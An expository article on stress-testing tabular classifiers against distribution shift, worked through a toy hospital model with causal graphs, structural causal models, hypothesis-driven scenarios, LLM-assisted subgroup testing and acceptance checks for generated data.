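# Stress-testing tabular classifiers with causally generated scenarios

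## Distribution shift and how it makes a tabular classifier fail

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a class to a row of named features. For example, the row might give a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the class might be "sick" or "healthy". Developers fit the model to past rows whose true class is known, test it on other past rows, and then use it on new ones. If the process that produces the rows has changed in the meantime, the new rows follow a different distribution from the old ones. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it can make a classifier fail even if its code and parameters are unchanged. One way to look for such failures before deployment is to specify which variable or relationship might change, generate data in which only that has changed, and measure the classifier's performance on that data.

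For years the strongest tabular classifiers were ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost. Their main rivals now are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. These models take a set of labelled rows as input and classify new rows without further fitting. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that the open-source foundation models matched or outperformed trees and conventional neural networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but did worse than them on larger tables and on rows from groups absent from the training data.

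Newer models, known as tabular foundation models, are still vulnerable to distribution shift. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on real data with a known shift, such as a voter-turnout task with training rows from most of the United States and test rows from the South. ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.003 to 0.060, although their breakdown by type of pretraining data also shows a few small gains. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of the most common type, the prior-fitted network (PFN), to its pretraining, in which every task draws its labelled rows and query rows from the same process, so the network isn't prepared for cases where the processes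 differ.

### What held-out performance measures

Developers usually estimate a classifier's performance by setting aside a random part of the data as a test set, fitting the model on the rest, and counting its errors on the test set. This estimate is reliable only if the rows the model will classify in use come from the same distribution as the rows in the original data.

Whether a random split is appropriate depends on the task. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people who hold the same file of bank transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a random split matches her task. Bob wants to stop fraud in new transactions as they happen. A random split would let his model learn from transactions later than those in the test set, so his performance estimate would be too high.

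Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a simulated hospital where doctors order a laboratory test more often for sick patients than for healthy ones. Half of the patients have the disease (Y = 1) and half do not (Y = 0). The variable O records whether a doctor ordered the test. The probability of an order is σ(−1 + 2Y), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. This gives σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 for a healthy patient and σ(1) ≈ 0.73 for a sick one.

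Thams and colleagues fit a model that also uses the result of the test. A cruder classifier is easier to follow by hand: it returns "sick" whenever a doctor ordered the test and "healthy" otherwise. Silly as the rule looks, it isolates something a serious model could well pick up, because the order reflects the doctor's suspicion and so predicts disease before any result comes back. Among 1,000 patients the expected counts, rounded, are these:

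| | Test ordered, output "sick" | No test, output "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 366 | 134 | 500 |
| Healthy patients | 134 | 366 | 500 |

Recall is the share of sick patients whom the classifier labels sick, 366 out of 500. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it labels healthy, also 366 out of 500. Precision is the share of patients labeled sick who are sick, 366 out of 500. Accuracy is the share of all patients with the right label, 732 out of 1,000. All four come to 0.73, but only because the example is symmetrical, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and with σ(1) and σ(−1) adding up to 1. Once something in the hospital changes, the four values can differ.

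### Mechanisms and causal graphs

The table shows that test orders are associated with disease, but not why. A causal graph shows the reason with arrows that run from each direct cause to its effect and never form a cycle. With the test result L included, the hospital's graph has three arrows. Y → O is there because doctors order tests for people who seem ill, Y → L because the disease alters the result, and O → L because there is no result without an order. When no test is ordered, the dataset records L as 0.

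The joint distribution of Y, O and L gives the probability of every combination of their values. Along the arrows of the graph it factorises into one term per variable:

P(Y, O, L) = P(Y) × P(O | Y) × P(L | Y, O)

Each term is a mechanism, a rule that produces one variable from its direct causes. P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, P(O | Y) is the testing policy, and P(L | Y, O) is the behaviour of the test.

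Other factorisations, such as P(L) × P(O | L) × P(Y | O, L), are equally valid mathematically. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) use weather stations to explain why the causal one is preferable. Altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) carries over from one country to the other while P(altitude | temperature) does not. They also conjecture that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, while the others stay the same. The practice of changing one mechanism at a time relies quite heavily on this conjecture, which is a hypothesis about the world, not a theorem.

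Thams and colleagues show how a careless factorisation can produce an impossible shift. Suppose that age, A, also influences testing. An analyst could still write the distribution as P(Y) × P(O | Y) × P(L, A | O, Y) and alter only P(O | Y). The shifted data would then contain a different mix of ages, as though a new testing policy had made the patients older or younger. The calculation would run without error, but no change in a hospital's testing policy could produce such data.

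A structural causal model (SCM) goes one step further than the graph and gives every variable an equation and a noise term. For the hospital, one such model is:

- Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.5, otherwise 0
- O := 1 if U_O < σ(−1 + 2Y), otherwise 0
- L := Y − 0.5 + U_L if O = 1, otherwise 0

U_Y and U_O are uniform between 0 and 1, and U_L is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign := marks an assignment, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. To generate a patient, a program draws the three noise terms and works through the equations in causal order. For example, if U_Y = 0.3, U_O = 0.6 and U_L = −0.2, the patient is sick, the doctor orders the test because 0.6 is below 0.73, and the result is 0.3. If the same patient had been healthy, the doctor would not have ordered the test, because 0.6 is above 0.27. The model assumes that the noise terms are independent, meaning that no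 unrecorded factor influences two of the variables. The equations are given in this toy case, but an analyst has to estimate them for a real hospital.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the hospital decides to test everybody. The second equation becomes O := 1, and the arrow from Y to O disappears because disease no longer affects who gets tested. The average result among tested patients is then 0, since half are sick and half are healthy. Under the old policy it was 0.23, because most tested patients were sick. Selecting the tested patients from existing records is therefore a different operation from testing everyone. The classifier now labels every patient sick, so its recall is 1, its specificity is 0, and its precision and accuracy both drop to 0.50.

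A milder intervention keeps the arrow and changes the formula behind it. For example, an analyst can raise the −1 so that doctors become more likely to test any patient, while sick patients are still more likely to be tested than healthy ones.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Much of the machine-learning literature classifies shifts without a graph. Researchers write X for all the features together and Y for the class, and ask which part of P(X, Y) has changed.

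In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. The relationship between features and disease doesn't change, but the model may have learned it poorly for older patients because it had few examples of them. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of patients under 60 and 30% of those over 60. Its overall error rises from 7.5% when a tenth of the patients are over 60 to 17.5% when half are.

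Label shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed. For example, a disease becomes rarer or more common, but those who have it look the same as before. Label shift fits problems in which the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an outbreak, with one dataset from its onset and another from after preventive measures took effect. In the hospital example, label shift changes only the first mechanism. Suppose prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are now sick and 73 of them get a test, while 242 of the 900 healthy patients also get one. Recall, specificity and accuracy all stay at 0.73, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not detect the shift. But precision falls to 73 out of 315, or 0.23, which means more than three in four patients labeled "sick" are healthy.

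Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the relationship the classifier is supposed to have learned. In the pure form that Butler and colleagues define, P(X) stays the same. The hospital would also produce this shift if it allocated tests by lottery, giving every patient, sick or healthy, a 0.5 probability of getting one. Prevalence would still be 0.5 and doctors would still test half of all patients, but a test order would carry no information about whether a patient is sick, and all four measures would fall to 0.50. Software that monitors only the distribution of the inputs cannot detect this change, a limitation of conventional drift detectors that *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) points out.

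These three names are useful shorthand, but they overlap. The fall in prevalence was a label shift, and it also moved P(Y = 1 | O = 1) from 0.73 to 0.23. The names also don't identify which mechanism changed. Under the lottery, P(Y | O) is different even though only the testing policy changed. When O is the only feature and Y causes it, changing one mechanism cannot produce a pure covariate shift. A new prevalence alone changes P(Y | O). A new testing policy alone leaves P(Y) unchanged, so if P(Y | O) also stays the same, P(O) cannot change either. Both mechanisms would have to change together, in amounts that keep P(Y | O) fixed.

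Butler and colleagues illustrate this point with a hypothetical sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at the next. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and try reweighting, which gives some of the existing rows more influence, but it hardly helps. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient yields different numbers, and the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. They note that a change in P(Y | X) can come from an altered mechanism, a shift in some hidden common cause, or a change in who gets into the dataset. All of these can produce the same statistical pattern but require different fixes. They also think that several components usually shift at once in healthcare. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) likewise reports that covariate and label shift have been criticized as too narrow for common tasks, though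 both remain popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with.

### What "stress test" has meant

"Stress test" had a broader meaning in machine learning before anyone tied the term to causal models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022, first circulated in 2020) used it for evaluations that probe a model with specially designed inputs. They were worried about underspecified pipelines. A pipeline is the whole procedure for training and validating a model, and it is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. For example, a second classifier for the hospital could ignore test orders, rely on body temperature, and also score 0.73 on every measure. There is no reason to prefer either one based on held-out data, but under the lottery the first classifier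 drops to 0.50 while the second stays at 0.73.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguished three kinds of stress test. A stratified test reports performance separately for subgroups, such as age bands. A shifted test compares average performance on ordinary data and on data from an altered distribution. A contrastive test modifies individual inputs and checks whether the outputs change when, and only when, they should. In a case similar to the hospital example, they tested models that predict acute kidney injury from health records by altering the timing and choice of laboratory tests. They wanted developers to design stress tests for the intended application.

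That advice doesn't specify which changed data developers should test a classifier on. They could take records from another hospital, add noise to the columns or shuffle them, or generate new patients under a new policy, and these tests can give different results. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation*, a 2021 workshop paper, found that different choices in the design of a test can lead to different conclusions about the same learning methods. Lafrance and colleagues have since proposed "hypothesis-driven stress testing", in which the analyst names a relationship that might strengthen or weaken and an SCM generates the rows that would result.

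## Stating a shift as a hypothesis that can be tested

"The model might stop working if testing practice changes" is a sensible worry about the simulated hospital, but it is too vague to test. It doesn't specify in which direction practice might change, by how much, or what would count as failure, so an analyst could read almost any result as confirming it. In hypothesis-driven stress testing, the analyst specifies all three before generating any data.

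Suppose the hospital's laboratory is about to introduce a cheaper version of the test, and the hospital uses the crude classifier that returns "sick" whenever a doctor orders one. Let δ, the shift size, be the number that says how far a mechanism has moved, with 0 meaning no change. The worry can then become a scenario with seven parts:

| Part | The hospital's scenario |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The testing policy. Prevalence and the behaviour of the test stay the same. |
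| Reason | A cheaper test gives doctors less cause to hold back. |
| Direction | More orders for sick and healthy patients alike. The probability of an order becomes σ(−1 + δ + 2Y), with δ above 0. |
| Plausible range | δ from 0 to 1, which raises the share of patients tested from 50% to 69%. A neighbouring hospital that already has the cheaper test orders it for 69%. |
| Measure that should suffer | Specificity, because each extra order for a healthy patient is a false alarm. |
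| Failure threshold | Specificity below 0.60. The follow-up clinic has room for at most 200 of every 500 healthy patients. |
| Refuting result | Specificity of 0.60 or more at every δ from 0 to 1. |

In this toy case, specificity can be calculated without simulation. It equals 1 − σ(−1 + δ), which falls from 0.73 at δ = 0 to 0.50 at δ = 1 and crosses 0.60 at a δ of about 0.6, when doctors test 62% of patients. The classifier therefore fails within the plausible range, as expected. Accuracy falls only from 0.73 to 0.69 over the same range, because recall rises to 0.88 as doctors test more of the sick patients. The classifier would have passed if the tester had chosen accuracy as the measure, with the same threshold.

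The same scenario refutes the expectation for the other classifier, which relies on body temperature and ignores test orders. Its specificity stays at 0.73 throughout. This result is also useful because held-out data gave no reason to prefer either classifier.

The range and the threshold take the most judgment, and both are easy to adjust after the test if nobody has written them down. In a scenario where employees turn from professional treatment to self-help, Lafrance and colleagues predicted more false positives and set a minimum precision of 0.7, 40% above the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. They chose that margin for illustration, and a threshold tied to how people will use the output, such as the number of places in a clinic, is harder to dispute later.

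A scenario can also change several mechanisms at once. For example, the cheaper test might be less accurate as well as more common. If a classifier that uses the test result then fails, either change could be the reason, and the tester would have to rerun the scenario with one change at a time to find out which.

A stress test can't be passed or failed without an expected result and a threshold. Hasan and Kelly (2020) set neither in *Bayesian Stress Testing of Models in a Classification Hierarchy*, which examined how a change in one feature's distribution would affect three linked fraud classifiers. They altered the customers' ages in a simulated bank dataset and measured how far the predicted fraud probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions. The divergence was 0.024, and it was 0.007 when they instead made the transaction amounts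 much smaller. The predictions barely moved in either case, but we can't tell from these values whether they should have moved more or whether the classifiers made more mistakes.

### Scenario testing in finance

*Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti, 2017) traces banks' use of such scenarios to the early 1990s, when individual banks began to test their own trading and balance sheets. International rules required stress tests for market risk from 1996 and added credit risk in 2004. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve began the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, which includes an annual stress test of banks.

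The usual alternative was Value-at-Risk, an estimate of how bad the worst 1% of losses will be, based on the statistical distribution of a bank's portfolio. It has the same weakness as held-out accuracy. According to a Federal Reserve analysis that Gao and colleagues cite, the average bank's losses never exceeded its Value-at-Risk between December 2003 and April 2007, then exceeded it six times between June 2007 and March 2008. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes ordinary validation, which measures whether a model is accurate on average, from stress testing, which examines what happens under "severe but plausible" conditions.

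Gao and colleagues describe three ways of finding such conditions, and each has a counterpart for tabular classifiers. A bank can replay a past crisis, such as the crash of 1987 or 2008. This is objective, but the event may have little to do with present risks. The bank can instead ask experts to imagine an event, which is more relevant but subjective, and the results are hard to interpret when nobody knows how probable the event is. It can also simulate many movements of prices and rates and keep those that hurt its portfolio most, but this takes a lot of computing when there are many risk factors. The hospital could likewise replay the last time it changed its testing policy, ask its doctors what might change next, or have a program search for the shift that does the most damage.

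### Why a few reasoned tests can beat many

Testers who don't know where a classifier might fail can use software that searches a dataset for subgroups, such as women over 60 with high blood pressure, where the classifier does worse than average. As Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) explain in *Context-Aware Testing*, every subgroup the software examines amounts to a separate hypothesis test, and some will look bad by chance.

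If a classifier does as well on each of 100 subgroups as it does overall, testing each subgroup at the 5% level will produce an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Subgroups usually overlap, which changes this probability but not the expected number of false alarms.

The obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of 100 tests has to reach the 0.05% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, but it also makes the tests miss more real failures. Suppose a single test at the 5% level would detect a weak subgroup 80% of the time. If the tester examines five subgroups, the corrected test detects the weak one about 59% of the time, and if the tester examines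 100, about 25% of the time (assuming a two-sided test with a normally distributed statistic). Milder corrections limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported failures that are not real. They reduce power less than the Bonferroni correction does, but they still reduce it.

This argument applies in full to a fixed set of real rows. With a causal model, a tester can generate a million patients for every scenario and nearly eliminate sampling error. But generating more patients doesn't correct errors in the model's equations, which come from a limited number of real rows. A search through hundreds of shifts can therefore find errors in the equations as well as weaknesses in the classifier. Someone also has to judge whether each damaging shift could really happen, which is feasible for five shifts but hardly for five hundred.

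### Context-aware testing

Rauba and colleagues proposed choosing the subgroups by context, meaning knowledge about the problem that the numbers alone don't contain. Their program, SMART Testing, uses a large language model (LLM) and works in four steps:

1. Hypothesis generation: the LLM reads a description of the dataset, with its column names and any instructions from the user, and proposes groups on which the classifier might fail, with a reason for each.
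2. Operationalisation: it turns each proposal into a condition on the columns, such as age ≥ 72.
3. Self-falsification: the program compares accuracy on the rows that meet the condition with accuracy overall, and discards proposals that the data don't support.
4. Reporting: it writes up the tests, the results and the likely causes of failure.

On one healthcare dataset, the LLM predicted that the classifier would do poorly on elderly patients because their other illnesses complicate prediction, and accuracy for them did differ from the average by 0.194. The data did not support its equally plausible-sounding prediction that the classifier would do poorly on patients with two or more additional illnesses. Accuracy for them differed from the average by only 0.027 (p = 0.90).

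To test for false alarms, Rauba and colleagues added growing numbers of meaningless synthetic columns to five real datasets on loans, breast cancer, diabetes, criminal recidivism and education. Data-only search programs used these columns to define many of their subgroups, and did so more as columns were added. SMART consistently avoided them. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage depends on informative column names. An LLM could infer little from a table whose columns are labeled V1 to V28.

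They also measured how often each method misses a real failure. For this they simulated recidivism data with five features (gender, race, age, income and education), fitted a predictor, and replaced some of its outputs for one, two or three of five subgroups with random guesses. The false-negative rate is the share of corrupted subgroups that a method fails to find, averaged here over 20 runs:

| Method | One corrupted subgroup | Two | Three |
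|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Divexplorer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Sliceline | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Pysubgroup (both versions) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Autostrat | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

With one corrupted subgroup, SMART succeeds in only one more run out of 20 than Divexplorer. Its lead is much clearer with two or three, although with three it still misses more than a third of the failures. The setting also favors SMART, because the method starts from common knowledge, and race, gender and age are the first things most people would check in a recidivism model.

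Common knowledge can include prejudice, so Rauba and colleagues tested whether the LLM's assumptions about ethnicity would make it pick the wrong group. They corrupted 1% of the predictions for either white or black people. SMART identified the affected group about 78% of the time in both cases, and 98% of the time when 5% were corrupted.

In their tests on real prostate cancer data, SMART's advantage over data-only programs depended on its self-falsification step, which checks the LLM's guesses against data. On data that the search had not used, accuracy in SMART's top subgroup differed from accuracy on the remaining patients by 0.37 for a logistic regression and 0.26 for XGBoost. Sliceline, the best of the data-only programs, found gaps of 0.26 and 0.18. Without self-falsification, SMART's gaps fell to 0.17 and 0.09.

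SMART tests a classifier on subgroups of existing rows and generates no shifted data. It could discover, for example, that the classifier does badly on patients over 72 whom the hospital has already seen. But it could not test the scenario in which the medical test becomes cheaper and doctors order it for patients who would have gone without it under the old policy, because no existing row records what the new policy would produce.

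### Tests proposed by language models since 2025

SMART used GPT-4. Researchers have since given newer models more of the work, but have not always had them state a hypothesis. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, built a crew of LLM agents that checks credit and fraud models, including on what they call shifted inputs. The crew made these inputs by giving numeric features random new values. Precision fell from 97.6% to 54.1% on a card-fraud dataset and from 97.2% to 52.2% on a loan-default dataset. The crew named no mechanism behind the shifts, so a bank could not tell what event would cause such a drop or whether to expect one.

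The agent in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) comes closer to stating a scenario. It talks with practitioners about where they will use a model and picks relevant shifts from a catalogue, but it audits image classifiers. For tabular models, Rezaei (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, derives hypotheses from a model's errors. LLM agents read the rows with the largest errors, guess what structure the model has missed, and write a correction as code. The corrections improved the base model on all nine benchmarks, though Rezaei describes them as hypotheses, not validated mechanisms.

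In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how often an LLM's proposals are right, using models in which they had planted flaws. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies the predicted risk was too low for one group of patients, in others the effect of a risk factor was reversed, and in the rest the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary value of a variable such as blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them.

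The LLM also reported many other things. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model at all. The LLM also listed 601 unexpected relationships between patient features and outcomes in the unflawed models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly drawn feature pairs. After a check on the training data, the figure rose to 33%, about the same as the 30% for a simple regression scan.

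As with SMART, the LLM produced plausible candidates easily, and much of their reliability came from the check. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) builds this division into its design, using an LLM in two stages and ordinary programs for confounder adjustment and the final validity checks. Without such controls, the error rate can be very high. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which studies LLMs that propose descriptions of a model's behaviour, between 40% and 100% of the discoveries made by uncontrolled methods were false.

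A bank that buys an LLM agent for model validation would want to know what the agent adds to the bank's existing tests. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) proposes crediting an agent only for faults that the bank's fixed tests have missed. The paper includes a set of synthetic credit scorecards containing five faults, three of which the fixed tests already report. A scripted "parrot" that repeats the test results scores three out of five when all faults count, but zero out of two under the proposed rule. Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet run the protocol on a real LLM agent.

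None of these systems uses its hypotheses to generate tabular rows under an altered mechanism. They provide evidence that LLMs can suggest where an existing model is weak, which is a somewhat different task from predicting how a hospital or a market will change.

### Failures that nobody expects

The main objection to hypothesis-driven testing is that people test for the failures they already expect. Liu and Yang's study gives this objection some support. A script they wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24 flaws, one more than the LLM, but their prompt had also named those three kinds to the LLM. They acknowledge that the study doesn't show what an LLM would find without that hint. In their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), they similarly concluded that a short script can match an LLM if its author already knows what kind of fault to expect, which is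 the hard part.

In 2026 the European Central Bank ran a reverse stress test on 110 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *La BCE pubblica i risultati della prova di stress inversa* (2026). The supervisor fixed the damage, a fall of three percentage points in a bank's core capital ratio, and asked each bank to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reported that some of the banks concentrated mainly on tariffs. Together, the banks also covered wars, energy and supply disruptions, sanctions and cyberattacks, according to insider.gr's Greek news report *ΕΚΤ*. A single team can therefore miss scenarios that other teams think of, which is a reason to collect scenarios from several people working independently. Working back from the damage to a cause may also help, since it makes a tester look beyond the changes that come to mind first.

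Testers can also get around the problem with a broad search, which can be used alongside expert hypotheses. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which deals with failure audits of language models, treats search programs as possible sources of hypotheses, provided that testers keep the search separate from the validation that follows. A tester of tabular classifiers could use a program to look for damaging shifts, drop those for which no expert can find a reason, and write up the rest with a range, a measure and a threshold. The tester would then test these hypotheses on newly generated rows. Ahmadi Achachlouei also suggests that whenever an agent finds a fault that a fixed test could have caught, banks add that test to their standard set.

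Search can also miss shifts, because a program can only change the mechanisms that the causal model contains. If the hospital's graph has no variable for laboratory equipment, no setting of its parameters corresponds to the arrival of a new machine. A laboratory technician might well think of that shift and can ask the analyst to add the variable.

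## Building a causal model that generates test data

An analyst can simulate a cheaper laboratory test only if the model has an equation for the testing policy. The toy hospital came with its equations, but for a real dataset the analyst has to work out which variables cause which, fit an equation to each one, and check whether the generated rows resemble the real ones. Lafrance and colleagues did this for the OSMI survey of mental health in technology workplaces, which has 23 variables. Their classifier predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment.

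### Drawing the graph

Experts can draw some arrows straight away, such as the one from age to blood pressure, since blood pressure can't affect age. Where they are unsure, a causal discovery algorithm can infer arrows from the data. Lafrance and colleagues used the PC algorithm, which tests whether variables are independent.

Suppose a hospital records the temperature, the number of patients, the number of doctors on duty and the average waiting time every day. Heat brings in more patients, and waits are longer when there are more patients or fewer doctors. The PC algorithm would work as follows:

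1. It links every pair of variables with a line that has no arrowhead, which makes six lines.
2. It tests each pair for independence. The hospital sets its rosters months ahead, so the number of doctors is unrelated to the temperature and to the number of patients. The algorithm removes these two lines.
3. It repeats the tests while holding other variables constant. Among days with the same number of patients, waits are no longer on hot days than on cool ones, so it removes the line between temperature and waiting time.
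4. It looks for colliders, which are variables with two causes that have no line between them. Patients and doctors both connect to waiting time, and they are independent when waiting time is left free to vary. Only one arrangement fits this pattern: patients → waiting time ← doctors.
5. It adds an arrowhead to any other line if the opposite direction would create a cycle or a collider that the tests have ruled out.

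The last step has no effect here, and the line between temperature and patients stays without an arrowhead. An arrow in either direction implies the same independences, so these tests can't distinguish the two directions, however many days of data the hospital records. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and PC identifies the class, not the true graph within it. The analyst can orient the line by forbidding an arrow from patients to temperature.

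The result also depends on the independence tests. PC keeps a line between two variables if a test rejects independence at a chosen significance level, often 5%. With few rows, the tests miss weak relationships, so PC deletes real arrows. A more lenient level keeps more of the real arrows but also some false ones. Tables that mix numbers and categories need several kinds of test. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) used one for pairs of numbers, another for pairs of categories and a third for mixed pairs.

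For OSMI, Lafrance and colleagues specified that age, gender, self-employment and family history have no causes in the model, and that seeking treatment has no effects. These constraints settled the arrow directions that PC had left open. The constraint on treatment is debatable because someone who has sought treatment has probably learned which care options their employer offers, and the graph excludes that effect. They acknowledge that a survey taken at a single time can't establish what came first, so they rely on the wording of a question to place mental health's interference with work before treatment.

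They checked the procedure on LUCAS, a small synthetic dataset with a known graph, and PC recovered the graph exactly. OSMI's graph is probably harder to recover. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) cites earlier findings that discovery algorithms often struggle with more than 10 features.

Additional data can help if they come from different conditions. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that changes in mechanisms can help identify causal structure that a single distribution leaves undetermined. Records from before and after a hospital changed its testing policy would therefore be useful.

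### Fitting the equations

Once the graph is complete, each variable needs an equation that generates it from its direct causes. Lafrance and colleagues keep these equations simple:

| Variable | How the model generates it |
|---|---|
| Number with causes | A weighted sum of the causes, plus normal noise |
| Two categories, with causes | A weighted sum plus normal noise, passed through the logistic function; the second category if the result is above 0.5 |
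| Three or more categories, with causes | One noisy weighted sum per category; the category with the highest value |
| Number without causes | A random draw from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the real values |
| Category without causes | A random draw with the real frequencies |

The weights come from ordinary linear and logistic regressions. In the toy hospital, doctors ordered the test for 366 of 500 sick patients and 134 of 500 healthy ones. A logistic regression on these counts gives an intercept of ln(134/366) ≈ −1.00 and a weight for disease of about 2.01, which nearly recovers the true policy, σ(−1 + 2Y).

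The size of the noise matters too. For a sick patient, the weighted sum is 1 and the true probability that doctors order the test is 0.73. If the model adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 and picks the more likely category, it reproduces that probability. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability rises to 0.84, and a test order predicts disease better in the generated data than it does in the hospital.

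A more flexible equation would often fit better, but its parameters would be harder to interpret. In a logistic regression, a single weight represents how strongly work interference affects the decision to seek treatment, and the analyst can change that weight without changing anything else. The classifier under test can still be as complex as its developers like, because the restriction to simple equations applies only to the generator.

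### Generating rows in causal order

The program generates each row in causal order, with every variable coming after its causes. Tugnoli and colleagues show what can happen without this order in TabPFN, a tabular foundation model that can also generate tables. TabPFN generates columns one by one from left to right, basing each value on all the columns before it.

In the hospital example, this would cause trouble if waiting time were the first column. Patients and doctors are independent overall, but not among days with the same waiting time. If many patients came and the wait was still short, there were probably many doctors. A generator that starts with waiting time has to reproduce this dependence precisely to make patients and doctors independent over all days. With unlimited data it would, but with limited data, estimation errors leave a false correlation between the two.

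Tugnoli and colleagues measured the effect on a synthetic dataset whose graph has the same shape. Two variables that should have been independent had an average correlation of −0.15 when TabPFN learned from 20 rows, and −0.03 when it learned from 500. When they generated the columns in causal order, each from only its direct causes, the correlation was 0.004 or less in both cases.

### Assumptions and how they fail

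The model relies on several assumptions that the data can't fully check.

The PC algorithm assumes that the dataset records every common cause of its variables. Suppose doctors order the test for frail patients, frailty also makes people ill, and the dataset doesn't record frailty. Disease and test orders are then associated, so the analyst draws an arrow from disease to orders. If a vaccine prevents half of all cases, test orders in the generated data fall from 50% to 38% of patients. In the real hospital they stay at 50%, because patients are as frail as before. The precision of the crude classifier, which labels every tested patient sick, drops to 0.48 in the generated data but to 0.37 in the real hospital. A variant of PC called FCI allows for hidden common causes, but its output is less specific.

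PC assumes faithfulness, which means it treats every independence in the data as evidence of a missing arrow. Some independences have other causes, as in the toy hospital. The dataset records the test result as 0 when there was no test, and a real result is almost never exactly 0. The result column therefore shows whether a doctor ordered the test, and once it is known, disease adds no information about the order. With a perfect independence test, PC would delete the arrow from disease to test orders, the mechanism the scenario is meant to change. The analyst can prevent this by requiring the arrow.

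In the OSMI graph, interference with work leads people to seek treatment. Successful treatment presumably also reduces the interference, but the graph can't include both effects because it can't contain cycles. As a result, making people in the model less inclined to seek treatment doesn't make their work suffer more, though in reality it might.

The causal model needs the correct functional form. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, a straight line fitted to the data can be nearly flat. Blood pressure then has almost no effect on risk in the generated rows, and a scenario that increases this effect by 50% barely changes them.

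According to Lafrance and colleagues, violations of the first three assumptions can produce wrong arrows or biased weights, and non-linear relationships make the generated data less realistic.

### The acceptance checks

Before changing any mechanism, Lafrance and colleagues put the unmodified model through three checks. The first is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which psychologists use to judge statistical models of questionnaires. It compares S, the matrix of covariances between variables in the real data, with Σ, the matrix that the model implies:

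χ² = (N − 1) × [ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p]

RMSEA = √max(0, (χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

N is the number of rows, p is the number of variables, vertical bars stand for a determinant, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of distinct variances and covariances minus the parameters the model uses to reproduce them. If the matrices are identical, χ² is 0. For a correct model, sampling error makes χ² about as large as df, so the RMSEA formula subtracts df. For example, 1,001 rows, a df of 182 and a χ² of 1,000 give an RMSEA of 0.067.

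In their first check, Lafrance and colleagues accept a model if its RMSEA is at most 0.08. The second check compares each column's distribution in real and generated data. For numeric columns, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and require a p-value above 0.05. For categorical columns, they require Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, to be below 0.1. In the third check, they train a classifier on real rows and compare its performance on unseen real rows and on generated ones.

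| | OSMI | LUCAS |
|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (limit 0.08) | 0.0678 | 0.0152 |
| Degrees of freedom | 182 | 44 |
| XGBoost precision, real / generated rows | 0.796 / 0.796 | 0.825 / 0.821 |
| Random forest precision, real / generated rows | 0.809 / 0.806 | 0.809 / 0.807 |

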